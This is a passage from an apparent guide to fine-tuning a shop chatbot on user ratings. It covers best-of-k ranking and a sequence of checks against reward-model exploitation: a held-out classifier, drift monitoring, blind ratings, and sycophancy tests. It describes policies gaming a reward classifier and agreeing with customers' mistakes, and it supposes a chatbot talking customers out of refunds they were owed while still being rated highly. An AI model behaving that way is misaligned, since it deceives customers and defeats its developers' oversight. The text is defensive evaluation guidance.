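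Picking the best of k replies makes any particular reply at most k times as common. With k = 4, the share of apologies in the earlier example rises from 0.1% to 0.4%, while the share of excellent replies rises from 10% to 34%. If the policy learns to reproduce the selected replies exactly, its actual average rating rises from 3.85 to 3.96. That equals the best result in the earlier table of β values, and the developer doesn't have to search for the right β.

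This protection weakens with each round. If the developer repeats the process with the same frozen classifier, the share of apologies rises from 0.4% to 1.6%, 6%, 23% and, after the fifth round, 64%. A high threshold is also risky. At 4.5, the fine-tuning data would contain only apologies.

Two variants change the replies less. In the first, which Chai uses, the developer leaves the policy's weights unchanged and uses the classifier to choose among candidates each time a customer writes. The fourfold limit then holds permanently, but each reply takes four times as much compute to generate. In the second, the classifier discards the worst-scoring quarter of replies and the developer fine-tunes on the rest, which makes any remaining reply at most a third more common. The second variant also relies on the classifier's judgement of bad replies, which is an advantage because users' low ratings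 tend to be more trustworthy than their high ones.

Ranking limits how far the policy moves in any direction, which limits both the harm from classifier and rating errors and the benefit. This is probably a good tradeoff for a small project with a few thousand noisy ratings.

### A sequence of checks for a small project

If the developer chooses reinforcement learning, they should prepare the first check before training starts. They divide the rated conversations by user, so that no user's ratings appear in both parts, and train a second classifier on the smaller part. This classifier must never supply the reward, and it should start from a different pretrained model, because Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models built from the same one tend to share errors. A fifth of the users may be enough, since the second classifier only has to track averages over many replies.

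At regular intervals during training, the program generates eight replies to each of a few hundred fixed prompts. It records the KL divergence, the average reply length and the number of clearly different replies per prompt. It also counts the phrases that looked suspicious before training, and any other word that has become at least twice as common. Nie and colleagues make similar counts after each stage of training, so they can tell which stage introduced a habit. They also used a program to remove overused phrases from the training data and prompts, and such phrases became 60% less common in live conversations.

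Both classifiers score these replies. The training classifier's average will nearly always rise faster, because the policy learns from that classifier's errors as well as its correct judgements, so a gap alone is no reason to stop. Suppose the training classifier's average is 0.30 points above its starting value after 200 steps and 0.55 above it after 400, while the second classifier's is 0.20 above and then 0.18. The second average has stopped rising, so the developer should stop training and return to the version at which it was highest. If the developer uses the second classifier to choose among dozens of runs, the chosen run will have scored highest partly because it suits that classifier's errors.

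Next, people rate old and new replies without knowing which model wrote them. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes about 400 ratings of each model to detect an average difference of 0.2 points four times out of five. For whole conversations, Nie and colleagues show annotators a reply from each model at every turn and continue with one of the two at random, so the history favours neither model. In comparisons of successive versions before launch, people preferred the newer version 50.2% to 52.5% of the time, but the reward model had predicted 53.6% to 57.6%.

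Several raters should judge each reply. When Nie and colleagues tested a reward model against single annotators' choices, training appeared to make no difference (59.0% accuracy before and after). On pairs where three annotators agreed, accuracy rose with training from 66.8% to 70.9%.

The last tests measure accuracy and sycophancy without asking anyone's opinion of the replies. To test accuracy, the developer checks dates, prices and policies in the new replies against the shop's records. To test sycophancy, the developer gives the chatbot prompts that contain mistakes, such as a customer's belief that the shop insures every parcel, and counts how often it agrees. The developer needs to run the same tests on the model from before reinforcement learning. With 300 sycophancy prompts, a rise in agreement from 10% to 18% would be distinguishable from chance, but a rise from 10% to 13% would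 not. OpenAI released its GPT-4o update without a specific test for sycophancy.

| Check | Can it detect classifier error? | Can it detect rating error? |
|---|---|---|
| Second classifier | Yes, unless both classifiers share the error | No |
| KL divergence, length, variety and phrases | Shows a change, but not whether it is harmful | Shows a change, but not whether it is harmful |
| Blind ratings of old and new replies | Yes, by comparing the real gain with the predicted one | No |
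| Accuracy and sycophancy tests | Yes, if it causes a fault they cover | Yes, if it causes a fault they cover |
| Later outcomes, such as parcels received | Yes, if it affects the outcome | Yes, if it affects the outcome |

None of these checks can detect a fault that people rate highly, that no test covers and that does not show up as a problem in the shop's records. A chatbot might talk customers out of refunds they were entitled to. The customers would leave satisfied, their parcels would arrive, and the shop would record fewer refunds, which the developer might count as a success. Harm to a small group is also easy to miss, because a few hundred test prompts may not represent that group. Reading a random sample of conversations, including highly rated ones, may reveal such faults but cannot rule them out.
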